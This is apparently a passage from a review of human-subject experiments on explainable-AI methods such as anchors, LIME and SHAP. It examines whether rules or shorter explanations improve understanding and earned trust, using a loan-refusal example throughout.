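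The students also predicted how a computer system would answer questions about two pictures. With anchors, 93% of their predictions were right for one picture and 99% for the other, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. But students with anchors made predictions for only about half as many questions as students with LIME, so they got fewer right in total.

Ribeiro and colleagues consider accuracy on the answered cases the better test, because people who are often confident and wrong don't really understand a model. The results for one picture support their view. Without explanations, students answered 40% of the questions about it and got 62% of those right. With LIME, they answered 72% and got 58% of those right, so LIME made them more willing to answer but no more accurate.

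It is less certain that students relied on the anchors alone to decide when to answer. Students with one anchor answered 43% of the income cases and got them all right, although anchors for that data covered only about a tenth of cases on average. Either they saw unusually broad anchors, or they also used the ten examples and their own knowledge of who earns a high income.

### Answering every case

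Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to remove these difficulties. Participants had to answer every question, so they could no longer raise their accuracy by answering only the ones a narrow explanation covered. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so participants couldn't do well by guessing a person's true income and assuming the model had got it right. They also took each test before and after seeing explanations.

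The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They predicted a model's output for movie reviews or for the same kind of income data. In one test, they studied 16 examples and predicted new cases from memory, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the other, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted whether an edit to the case would change the output. In the second round of that test, they could see an explanation of the original output while they answered.

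This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the 95% margin of error. The upper two rows combine both tests, and the lower two combine both datasets.

| | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | +1.0 (±9.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| Income data | +11.3 (±8.8) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| New cases | +5.7 (±9.1) | +0.9 (±10.5) |
| Edited cases | +5.3 (±10.6) | +5.7 (±7.9) |

Only the gain for LIME on the income data was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that scores are better than rules, because the two gains on the income data differ by about six points and each has a margin of error of almost nine. Some combinations of method and dataset had only about three participants. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but no group took the tests twice without them, so some of it could come from seeing the same examples a second time.

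The loan example shows how much the option to decline can matter. The lender refuses applicants who have a missed payment and also have high debt, a short time in the job, or both. Suppose a reader knows only the anchor "if there is a missed payment and high debt, the model refuses" and must predict the decision for all eight combinations of the three features. The rule covers two of them. A reader who can decline the other six gets both predictions right, while one who must guess those six at random gets five of the eight right on average, the same as always answering "approve".

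Misreading the rule would improve a reader's test score. Someone who takes it to mean that the model refuses *only* these applicants gets seven of the eight right, but wrongly expects approval for the applicant with a missed payment, a short time in the job and low debt. Someone who concludes from the SHAP scores that a missed payment always leads to refusal also gets seven right, but wrongly expects refusal for the applicant whose only problem is a missed payment. A high score on a test with forced answers therefore doesn't prove that someone has read the explanation correctly.

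Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. LIME got higher average ratings than Anchors on both the reviews (4.78 versus 3.86) and the income data (5.36 versus 4.99). Across all methods, the ratings did not predict whether participants would answer correctly, although a small relationship remains possible.

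### When explanations made predictions worse

In a later experiment, LIME and Anchors explanations hurt workers' predictions more than they helped. In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model to write a sentence describing the pattern in about ten of a classifier's outputs. They compared these sentences with LIME and Anchors explanations by asking 23 online workers to predict the outputs of income models before and after reading them.

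| Explanation | Predictions improved | Predictions got worse |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15% | 38% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |

Average accuracy fell more with Anchors than with LIME, although these percentages suggest that Anchors did slightly less damage. On edited cases, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 55.4% with Anchors and from 71.5% to 67.7% with LIME. On new cases, it fell by 3.9 percentage points with Anchors and 3.1 with LIME. There were too few workers for either comparison to show which method is worse.

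MaNtLE's success also calls for some caution. Menon and colleagues used only cases in which its sentence expressed at least 85% confidence, because workers in a pilot study had rated less confident explanations lower. The MaNtLE readers also started with the lowest accuracy on edited cases (53.8%), so they had the most room to improve.

A typical MaNtLE explanation was that, 95% of the time, income is above $50,000 if a person's education is anything other than "dropout". This is also an if-then rule, with a percentage and a single condition that applies to a large group of people, so the poor result for Anchors is not evidence against rules in general. In a separate survey of 25 people with at least some university education, participants found anchors informative, but Menon and colleagues report that they liked them less overall because of their low coverage.

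### Picking out the features in a rule

The most favorable result for rules among lay readers comes from Delaunay, who recruited 280 people online with at least a high school education. Half judged whether criminal defendants were likely to reoffend, using eight features, and the rest judged people's risk of obesity, using 15. For each topic, six groups each saw one type of explanation (LIME, Anchors or counterfactual) as either a chart or bulleted text, and a control group saw only the model's output. Each of the 14 groups had 20 people.

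Every participant judged four people. For each one, participants made a prediction, saw the model's output and any explanation, and ticked the features they thought the model had used. They could then change their prediction.

Delaunay measured the share of ticks that matched the features in the explanation. In the obesity task, the median was 0.9 with Anchors, a little over 0.5 with LIME, and 0.3 with counterfactuals, about the same as in the control group. The type of explanation also had a significant effect in the reoffending task. But these tests compared all the types at once, and counterfactuals scored so low that a significant result doesn't by itself show that Anchors beat LIME.

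He also measured how many of the explanation's features people found. The type of explanation affected this only in the obesity task. There, people found more of the features in LIME and Anchors explanations when they read text, and more of the features in counterfactuals when they saw a chart.

Rules had the advantage of being shorter. In Delaunay's example of an obesity explanation, the anchor had three conditions, while LIME listed five features and combined the rest in a bar labeled "Other features". A reader can copy three items more easily than five. But length can't fully explain the results, because the counterfactual in the same example named only two features, and counterfactuals did worst. The smart-home experiment by Das and colleagues capped its explanations at three items, which makes it a fairer comparison of form.

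Readers may instead have differed in how complete they thought the explanation was. A counterfactual is not meant to list every feature the model used, and Delaunay suggests that people filled the gap with features they expected to matter. The LIME chart had a bar for other features, so readers could see that the model had used more than the five named. Anyone who ticked some of those unnamed features was right about the model but lost marks. An anchor has no such bar, so its readers had less reason to tick features it didn't name.

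Delaunay's test supports the claim that people can tell which features a rule includes, which is narrower than his conclusion that rules are the most effective way to explain how an AI system works. The anchor in his example predicted obesity for people aged 23 to 26 with a family history of obesity and no physical activity. Someone could tick all three features correctly without knowing what the model would predict for a 40-year-old with the same history and habits.

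His rules also gave more information than a plain if-then sentence. The chart for this anchor showed a confidence of 50% with family history alone, 71% with the age range added, and 90% with inactivity added as well. The text version also gave the effect of each condition. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the rule from the benefit of these figures.

### Feeling informed, and trusting the model

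Participants in the obesity task also rated their understanding differently depending on the explanation they had just read. The top quarter of ratings began at about 4.7 out of 5 for Anchors, 4.2 for LIME and counterfactuals, and 4 for the control group. Ratings did not differ significantly in the reoffending task, or in the questionnaire at the end of either task. Perceived understanding did not correlate with how well people picked out the features.

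Delaunay measured trust in three ways: a final questionnaire, the change in people's confidence in their own prediction, and how often they switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. The type of explanation alone had no significant effect on any of these in either task. These results therefore give little support to his conclusion that explanations increased trust.

The format did have some effect in the obesity task. Among people who had first disagreed with the model, those who saw charts became more confident in their prediction than those who read text. How often people switched depended on the combination of format and explanation type, and people with counterfactuals or no explanation were the most inclined to follow the model. Delaunay takes this as a sign that readers of LIME and Anchors had less confidence in the model. Lower confidence could be good or bad, since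 the model was wrong about 22% of the time on obesity and 33% on reoffending. The number of switches doesn't show whether people resisted its mistakes or its correct predictions.

The change in confidence was moderately correlated with the tendency to switch (0.43 for reoffending and 0.49 for obesity). Trust and reliance were therefore somewhat related in this experiment, unlike perceived and measured understanding.

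### Rules that cover every case

Anchors leave most cases uncovered, so experiments with them can't show whether people find rules difficult or just too narrow. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) avoided this problem by explaining whole models instead of single outputs. The same team ran the *CoAX* experiments with signed and unsigned scores. One group saw a small decision tree, which gives a prediction for every possible case. Another saw the weights of a linear formula, which participants could multiply by a case's values and add up. A third group sometimes saw the tree and sometimes the weights.

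The 340 participants predicted how a model would sort wines and mushrooms into two types, using six features. Another 300 recruits, almost half of the total, failed a comprehension check and did not take part. The tree and the formula each agreed with the model in 90% of the test cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

Neither trees nor weights were better on both datasets. On the mushroom data, people shown the tree predicted 78.7% of cases correctly while the explanation was visible, compared with 65.6% for people shown weights. On the wine data, people shown weights did better once the explanation was hidden, predicting 72.3% correctly compared with 63.9% for people shown the tree. Rawshan and colleagues point out that the wine features combine in a roughly additive way, which suits weights, while the mushroom data is less regular and its tree was slightly smaller. Making the explanations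 longer had no significant effect.

People also found the trees hard to remember. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. In a preliminary think-aloud study with 24 students, one student remembered the wrong threshold and others forgot which feature came next. With weights, people often only needed to remember which features pushed the output in which direction.

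This may partly explain the weak result for Anchors in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Anchors improved accuracy by only 0.9 points when participants had to predict from memory, but by 5.7 points when they could see the explanation. LIME improved it by about the same amount in both conditions. The differences are well within the margins of error, so this is only a plausible reading. Memory would also matter less to an applicant who can keep the letter.

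Rules did surprisingly badly in another task, in which participants changed one feature to alter the model's output. On the wine data, people with trees succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for people with weights, even though a tree's thresholds seem to show exactly how far a value has to move. There was no significant difference on the mushroom data.

People shown trees made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past the threshold they remembered. But the tree only approximated the model, and the model's actual threshold could be different. When Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants by computer, larger changes succeeded more often. Anchors could mislead people in the same way, since their ranges depend on how the software grouped the values. An applicant might treat the edge of a range as the lender's limit and pay off too little debt, or much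 more than necessary.

### Scope and weight

The best argument for a rule is that readers can check whether it applies. Hase and Bansal give an example in which a model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. After several words were replaced, including "bittersweet" with "teary", the model rated the review as negative. The anchor for the original review was the single word "bittersweet", so a careful reader could see that it did not apply to the edited version. The LIME explanation had a high starting value and gave small weights to five words, including the three that Hase and Bansal identify as changed, so a reader would reasonably but wrongly have expected the rating to stay positive.

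The anchor still didn't help predict the new rating. Knowing that an explanation doesn't apply can prevent a mistake, but it leaves the reader without an answer. This will happen often because most anchors have low coverage.

Rules also lack weights. One participant in Delaunay's experiment wanted to know "which specific characteristics had the most weighting". The loan applicant would have the same problem with the rule "missed payment and high debt", which doesn't show which condition mattered more. From her SHAP scores, she would at least know to look into the missed payment first.

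Adding Delaunay's confidence figures to the rule would restore some of this information. The model refuses 37.5% of all applicants, 75% of those with a missed payment, and all of those who also have high debt. The missed payment would then appear to raise the refusal rate by 37.5 percentage points, and high debt by another 25. If the designer listed debt first, the figures would be 37.5%, 50% and 100%, so debt would appear to add 12.5 points and the missed payment 50. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every order. A designer who adds the figures to a rule has to choose one order, and the reader needs to know that another order would give different numbers.

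## Does a shorter explanation improve comprehension?

Shorter explanations save time and often feel easier to use, but they don't reliably help people answer more questions correctly. The effect depends on the task. People find it easier to predict what a model will do when it has fewer parts. But in a small study of a music recommender, the people who received the most information understood the system best.

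Hardly any experiments have varied the length of a SHAP list or an anchor and then tested what people understood. Every SHAP chart in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' experiments with people covered five features, and Das and colleagues capped all their explanations at three items. Rawshan and colleagues varied length and found no significant effect, but their trees and weights described whole models rather than single decisions. The other evidence comes mainly from studies of handwritten rules, a formula for apartment prices, the music recommender, and simulated readers of SHAP charts.

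In most of these experiments, a short explanation fully described a simple system, whereas a shortened refusal letter only partly describes a complicated one. The experiments in effect compare the lender in the loan example with a simpler lender that refuses everyone with a missed payment. A designer who cuts the letter to "missed payment" describes the simpler lender's policy, even though the actual policy hasn't changed. Such experiments can therefore show how much effort extra items require, but not how much harm it does to leave them out.

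### Checking an answer against a set of rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked online workers to check meals for imaginary aliens, a subject nobody had prior knowledge of. Each question described an alien's situation, gave a set of if-then rules about its tastes, and asked whether a suggested meal fit the rules. In a parallel version, the aliens had symptoms and the rules were for choosing medicines.

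Narayanan and colleagues wrote the rules by hand and varied four things:

- the number of lines (2, 6 or 10)
- the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5)
- the number of new concepts (1 to 5)
- the number of times the same condition appeared (1 to 5)

A new concept is a name for a group of conditions. For example, one line might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and a later line might use "windy" as a condition.

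The researchers recruited 600 people and kept 452 after screening. Each extra line in a rule set added 3.8 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly about meals and 3.3 seconds for medicines, so ten lines took roughly half a minute longer than two. People also liked ten-line rule sets less than two-line ones, rating them about 1.3 points lower for meals and 1.5 points lower for medicines on a ten-point scale.

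Length had much less effect on accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall as the rule sets got longer, but after correction for the number of tests, the decline was significant only in the medicine version. In that version, people were also significantly more accurate when the rules contained more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder task sometimes makes people think more slowly and carefully.

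The same team's later, fuller study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), recruited 900 people and analyzed the answers of 367. Besides checking recommendations, participants made their own from the rules, which is a form of forward simulation, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

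This table shows the estimated effect of each kind of complexity. The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions, and a higher rating means people found the explanation harder to use.

| Addition to the rules | Extra time per answer | Change in difficulty rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1.0–1.2 seconds | +0.05 |
| One term in each conclusion | 1.6–2.4 seconds | +0.12 |
| One new concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds | +0.18 to +0.25 |
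| One repetition of a condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds | +0.06 to +0.07 |

New concepts significantly increased response times in both versions, while lines and terms did so in only one of the two. Repetition had no significant effect in either. Eight extra lines added only eight or nine seconds here, far less than in the 2018 study, so the effect of length on response time depends a lot on the details of the task.

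None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The type of question mattered much more. In the experiment on length, the odds of a right answer were about four to five times lower when participants judged the effect of a change than when they made a recommendation. Questions about changes also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. A refused applicant who wants to know what would get her the loan faces the harder kind of question, and a shorter letter may not help her much with it.

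Counting items can also be a poor way to estimate a reader's effort. In both studies, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a group of conditions wherever it was needed than when a separate line gave the group a name. A lender that replaced "missed payment, late fee and collections notice" with "adverse credit event" would shorten its letter from three items to one, but the applicant would have to find out what the new term meant.

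The design of these studies partly explains why accuracy held up. Participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, and the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, almost 60% of recruits in the 2019 study. The remaining participants could do the task and took the time they needed, so extra complexity mostly slowed them down. A refused applicant has not been screened this way and may give up on a long letter.

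### Predicting the model's output

Accuracy can fall when people have to do more work to reach an answer. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and then its output after a small change to that input. People became less accurate as the number of operations needed to run the model, the study's measure of complexity, increased.

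This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for rule sets. Someone reading ten if-then rules can skip the lines that don't apply, so they only need to scan most of the added length. Slack and colleagues counted steps in the calculation itself, and each extra step is a chance to make a mistake. The number of steps a reader has to carry out may therefore matter more than the number of items on the page.

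The largest test of length is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices in one New York neighborhood with the help of a model. The model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the model's formula, with a dollar amount for each feature, while others saw only its estimates.

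Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models' rounded estimates were the same for almost every apartment. The groups therefore differed only in how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and gave their own view of the price.

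People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's estimates most accurately. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. The researchers had not planned the analysis behind the eight-feature finding in advance.

The short formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount, which was simple enough to calculate mentally. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen this formula gave initial estimates closer to the model's, before they saw its prediction for that apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants had learned the dollar amounts from earlier cases.

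This is the best evidence that a short explanation can improve prediction, but it applies most directly to models that are simple. A shortened list could have worked here too, because the researchers had given bathrooms and floor area the same dollar amounts in both models, and the other six features made too little difference to change most of the rounded estimates. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a reader who added up only the top four scores would miss much more of the total.

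The eight-feature formula may have confused people for reasons besides its length. It gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to correct for overlap with other features, so an extra room appeared to lower an apartment's price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that such details could have affected their results.

### Removing conditions and merging them

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested the effect of simplifying explanations while keeping the cases the same. Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two examples with explanations, then judged six new specimens without explanations.

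Saribatur and colleagues showed one group full explanations. For the other groups, they removed irrelevant details, merged details that had the same effect, or did both. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. If all the flowers in question have spiky leaves, the explanation doesn't need that condition. If flowers growing in water and flowers growing in mud both count as needing water, the explanation can give the habitat as "water or mud" instead of only the one where the flower grows.

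Removing details made people significantly faster, while merging them made people significantly more accurate. A merged explanation isn't necessarily shorter, and it contains information that the original lacks. For example, someone who has only seen a flower growing in water can learn from a merged explanation that mud would count as well. This extra information, rather than brevity, may have improved accuracy.

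It was also safe to remove these conditions because they made no difference to any specimen in the experiment. Deleting "high debt" from the refused applicant's anchor would not be safe.

### Simulated readers of SHAP charts

Bin Rawshan and colleagues came closest to testing the length of SHAP explanations, but they used simulated readers, which are computer programs that imitate how people reasoned in the researchers' earlier experiments. Each program stores examples, gradually forgets them, and follows one of the strategies that students had described while thinking aloud. The researchers adjusted the programs to match their human participants' answers.

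They then ran 100 simulated readers in each condition and varied the number of features from one to nine. On the wine data, readers without explanations got worse at predicting the model as the number of features increased. Unsigned SHAP scores reduced this decline, and with signed scores accuracy went up instead.

The result for signed scores depends heavily on how the programs work. A simulated reader who sees signed scores adds them up without fatigue and chooses the label with the larger total. Real people might do worse with nine bars than with five. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present the results as hypotheses to test with people. The simulation also added new inputs to the cases, so it doesn't show what would happen if a designer hid some of the scores for a model with a fixed number of inputs.

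In the think-aloud sessions, students who saw signed scores often looked only at the largest bars, and considered the smaller ones when the positive and negative sides were nearly equal. A list of the largest few scores would probably be enough for these readers in clear cases, but in close cases it could leave out the smaller scores they would have used to decide.

### Following the model and catching its mistakes

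The two-feature formula helped people predict the model's estimates, but it didn't help them use those estimates. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's estimates. People who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the estimates than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. Those who saw the eight-feature formula deviated from the estimates the most.

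In their third experiment, with 999 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the model after seeing its estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ is their final one, and $m$ is the model's. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a model estimate of $1 million and changes their answer to $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the short visible formula and the long hidden one.

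To test whether people noticed serious mistakes, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models overpriced it because they valued each bathroom at $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula gave estimates closer to the models' inflated price than people who couldn't. The number of features made little difference, so a short formula didn't clearly help people avoid the error.

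The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned about the model. Thinking about each apartment first may have helped them notice the unusual ones. The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Half of them saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A visible formula again made people less likely to correct the mistake when there was no message, but it had no significant effect when there was one.

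Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the problem to information overload, but "distraction" may be a better word, because two dollar amounts are not much information. The formula gave people something to calculate, and they may have stopped looking at the apartment. If so, a short warning about the unusual case would solve the problem, but cutting an explanation from eight items to two wouldn't. In this experiment, people corrected mistakes better with more text because it drew their attention to what was unusual.

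*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 people read about the data behind a real-estate recommendation tool and then evaluated the tool. They read either a summary or a detailed account, presented either all at once or in steps.

People gave the best critiques when they could go through the detailed account in steps, which they found about as easy as the summaries. When the detailed account appeared all at once, it did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. People felt more comfortable with summaries but did not evaluate the tool better with them. The study had only 32 people in four groups, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that a long explanation can be hard to use because of how it is presented rather than how much it contains.

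### Building a general picture

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) make the strongest case for longer explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. They distinguish two ways of simplifying an explanation. Describing only part of how the system works makes the explanation less complete, while describing a simpler system than the real one makes it less sound. A letter that lists only the missed payment is less complete. If it adds that a missed payment always leads to refusal, it is also less sound.

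The system in their study recommended songs. It found people with similar tastes, collected the artists they liked, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, saw one of four sets of explanations:

| Explanation | How it described the choice of songs | What else it included |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process |
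| Medium | One simplified tree | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners |
| Complete but less sound | A tree with only one feature | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, an overview of the whole process |

All four groups also saw a list of the song features that the system could use. After each song, a researcher asked why the system had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues counted the correct and incorrect statements in participants' answers and in a final questionnaire, and converted the difference to a score from 0 to 10.

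The group with the fullest explanations had three of the four highest scores, and the best participant reached 8.4. In the final questionnaire, only members of this group correctly described how the system chose songs. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to offer the best balance, but most people who saw it scored near the bottom. Some of the worst scores also came from the group whose explanations, like a shortened SHAP list, were accurate but left much out.

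Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People in the two groups with the most complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and 4.6 that it didn't. In the other groups, the averages were 4.3 and 6.3. The overview of the whole process seemed especially useful. People seldom looked at it, but half of those who did later described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other part of the explanations. People showed almost no interest in the certainty figures, so adding information is not always worthwhile.

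More information had a cost as well. People who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them and had more unanswered questions. But participants with the more complete explanations still thought the benefits were worth the effort. (The explanation with a one-feature tree had a different problem, which was that people distrusted it.)

Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The conditions were also unusually favorable to long explanations, because participants had up to two hours and a researcher kept asking them questions. The scoring may favor fuller explanations too, since people who have read more facts can repeat more of them correctly, but that doesn't easily explain why the participants who read fuller explanations also made fewer false statements about features.

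People filled gaps with guesses even when they had the fullest explanations. Every participant assumed at some point that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One asked whether it considered the lyrics, although she had read the complete list of features several times. Readers of a shortened list have even less to check such guesses against.

### How much people want to read

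People don't always prefer the shortest explanation. In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions (*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*). Each explanation used one, two or three features. Some listed the most important features according to LIME, some were counterfactuals, and some were complex counterfactuals, which added an "even if" clause about a change that would not have been enough to alter the decision.

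Overall, participants rated explanations with one feature as understandable less than 75% of the time, and those with two or three features more than 80% of the time. Two features did slightly better than three. Participants rated the level of detail as sufficient about 35% of the time with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three.

The "sweet spot" that Liedeker and colleagues report at medium complexity is an average across three quite different types of explanation. Ratings for plain lists, the type most like a SHAP list, improved with every added feature. Ratings for counterfactuals hardly changed, and complex counterfactuals became less understandable as they got longer. The study therefore gives no reason to cut a plain list from three features to two, and it can't show at what length a list becomes too long.

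These ratings measure perceived understanding, because no question had a right answer. Liedeker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which larger representations of a model reduced participants' accuracy and confidence. People may want more detail than they can use, or less than they need, like the participants who preferred summaries of training data.

The best length also varies with the material. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations that list visual concepts. People were most accurate with eight or fewer concepts, while the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended a limit of 32. These numbers don't transfer directly to credit decisions, but they don't support a general limit of three or four.

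The limit on short-term memory doesn't show that a shorter explanation improves comprehension. As Lage and colleagues note, the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. But an item can be a meaningful group, so nine letters become three items if they spell CIA, FBI and NSA. Someone with a written explanation can also look back at it instead of remembering all of it.

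### One refusal, several tasks

The refused applicant's case helps explain the conflicting results. Suppose the lender's records are wrong about both her debt and her time in the job, and she would receive the loan if she got both corrected. Four possible letters would help her in different ways. Their lists are in order of importance.

| What the letter contains | Can she find the main reason? | Which errors can she find? | Can she tell whether correcting only her debt would be enough? |
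|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | Yes | Neither | No |
| Missed payment, high debt | Yes | Her debt | No, and she may wrongly think it would |
| Missed payment, high debt, short time in the job | Yes | Both | No |
| The lender's full rule, with a note that all three features apply | Yes, with some thought | Both | Yes, it would not |

A lay user needs only one item to find the main reason, and reading two more would probably take her only a few more seconds. Similarly, in the experiments with aliens, people found the line they needed and spent extra time on the rest.

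The shortest refusal letter is the worst for finding errors, because an applicant can't dispute a record that she doesn't know the lender used. In the apartment experiments, showing people more of the model made them less likely to correct a mistake, but they always saw all eight features of the apartment, so a shorter explanation hid nothing about the case. The explanation in a refusal letter may be the only place where the applicant sees what the lender has on record, so cutting it could remove the evidence she needs.

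To predict the effect of a correction, she needs to know the rule itself, which no list of features or scores contains, however long. The rule is a different kind of information, like the fact that mud counted as well as water, which helped people in the flower experiment.

She would also learn from the same sentence roughly how the lender treats everyone else. The sentence is short only because the lender's policy is simple. No comparable sentence exists for a model with hundreds of trees, so a designer who can show only a few items must choose which of the applicant's questions to answer.

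## Do short explanations raise trust, and is the trust earned?

In an experiment about a smart home, three-item explanations from SHAP and Anchors made lay people more confident in the system than its output alone did. A model has earned people's trust if they trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. The experiment couldn't test this because every output the participants saw was correct. A loan refusal letter harms an applicant if it makes her trust the lender's model even when the model has made a mistake about her.

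### Three sensor readings in a sentence

Das and colleagues asked 144 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to imagine they were remotely caring for Pat, an elderly patient with dementia. A model used sensors in Pat's home to infer what Pat was doing. The experiment covered 93 activities, such as bathing, cooking and leaving home. Each participant judged up to eight of them, and 12 people judged each activity.

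Participants read what Pat was doing before comparing five statements about it. One statement only repeated the activity, while the other four added reasons from SHAP, Anchors, LIME or LIME+. In one example, the SHAP and Anchors statements both give the activity as bathing "because at 15:24 movement in the shower area was detected". The SHAP statement adds "movement near the bathroom sink was detected", and the Anchors statement adds "movement near the front door was not detected".

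These sentences left out SHAP's scores and the if-then form of Anchors, so readers couldn't see how much each sensor had counted or that the anchor was supposed to hold for other cases. The experiment therefore compared the sensor readings each method selected, which may be why people had no significant preference between SHAP and Anchors.

LIME was the least popular method. People preferred LIME+, whose sentences also gave durations. This comparison is the closest the experiment came to varying the amount of detail, but in some of the published examples the two methods also named different sensors.

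### Preference and confidence

Participants preferred an explanation to the bare label 84.3% of the time, but four of the five statements were explanations, so people choosing at random would have picked one 80% of the time. Das and colleagues tested the difference between 84.3% and 15.7%, which would have been significant even if everyone had chosen at random. Comparing single statements is fairer. Each explanation got 21% of the choices on average, and the label got about 16%.

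Participants also rated their agreement with three claims about each statement:

| Claim | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| The smart home identified Pat's activity correctly | SHAP and the bare label scored higher than LIME and LIME+ |
| I am confident that it can track Pat's activity accurately | SHAP and Anchors scored higher than the bare label |
| It gives adequate justification | All four explanations scored higher than the bare label |

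The second row is the best evidence that short explanations raise trust, but the question began with "Given the explanation", which makes little sense for a statement without one. The third row is hardly surprising, because the bare label gave no justification.

In the first row, neither SHAP nor Anchors did significantly better than the label. Participants already knew what Pat was doing, so they may not have needed a reason to accept that the output was right. Das and colleagues conclude that SHAP increases confidence in the model's correctness, but on this question it did so only compared with LIME and LIME+.

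The LIME explanations made people doubt correct outputs. One justified "cooking" with a high reading from the kitchen thermostat, followed by moderate readings from the thermostat near the bathroom. Das and colleagues blame confusing wording, but the content may have mattered just as much. LIME explanations cited temperature sensors more often than SHAP and Anchors explanations did, and a bathroom thermostat is a strange reason to think that someone is cooking. If the model relied on it, people were right to distrust the model, even though this output was correct.

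### Was the confidence deserved?

Participants never had to predict an output or answer a question about how the model worked, so the experiment did not measure understanding. It also did not vary the number of items, and Das and colleagues leave length to future work.

The participants saw only activities that the model had recognized correctly. In tests, the model recognized 67% of instances on average across activities, but only 38% of instances of eating. Someone who became more confident that the smart home could track Pat could not have known that it would miss most meals.

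Das and colleagues also selected the explanations, limiting the experiment to activities for which every method had given an accurate one. They counted an explanation as accurate if it mentioned at least one sensor near where the activity happens. By this standard, 92.2% of SHAP explanations, 87.4% of Anchors explanations and 64.1% of LIME explanations were accurate. But the standard measures whether an explanation sounds sensible, and an explanation that does may not reflect what the model did.

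One SHAP explanation that failed attributed the output "sleep" to a closed pantry door, no movement near the fridge, and a low temperature near the kitchen. A model could reasonably treat a quiet kitchen as a sign that Pat was asleep, so this explanation may have been faithful. The selection removed the explanations most likely to cause doubt, but a real smart home would show them. A lender that sent out only sensible-sounding reasons could similarly gain trust without improving its model.

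A better test would include wrong outputs. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then switch. Switching to a correct suggestion counted as warranted trust, and switching from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion counted as overtrust. Among people without AI experience, 76.7% of those who saw a text explanation and 72.6% of those who saw a bar chart switched to the correct suggestion. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51.1% and 53.0%. The higher rates are desirable only if the same people also resist wrong suggestions.

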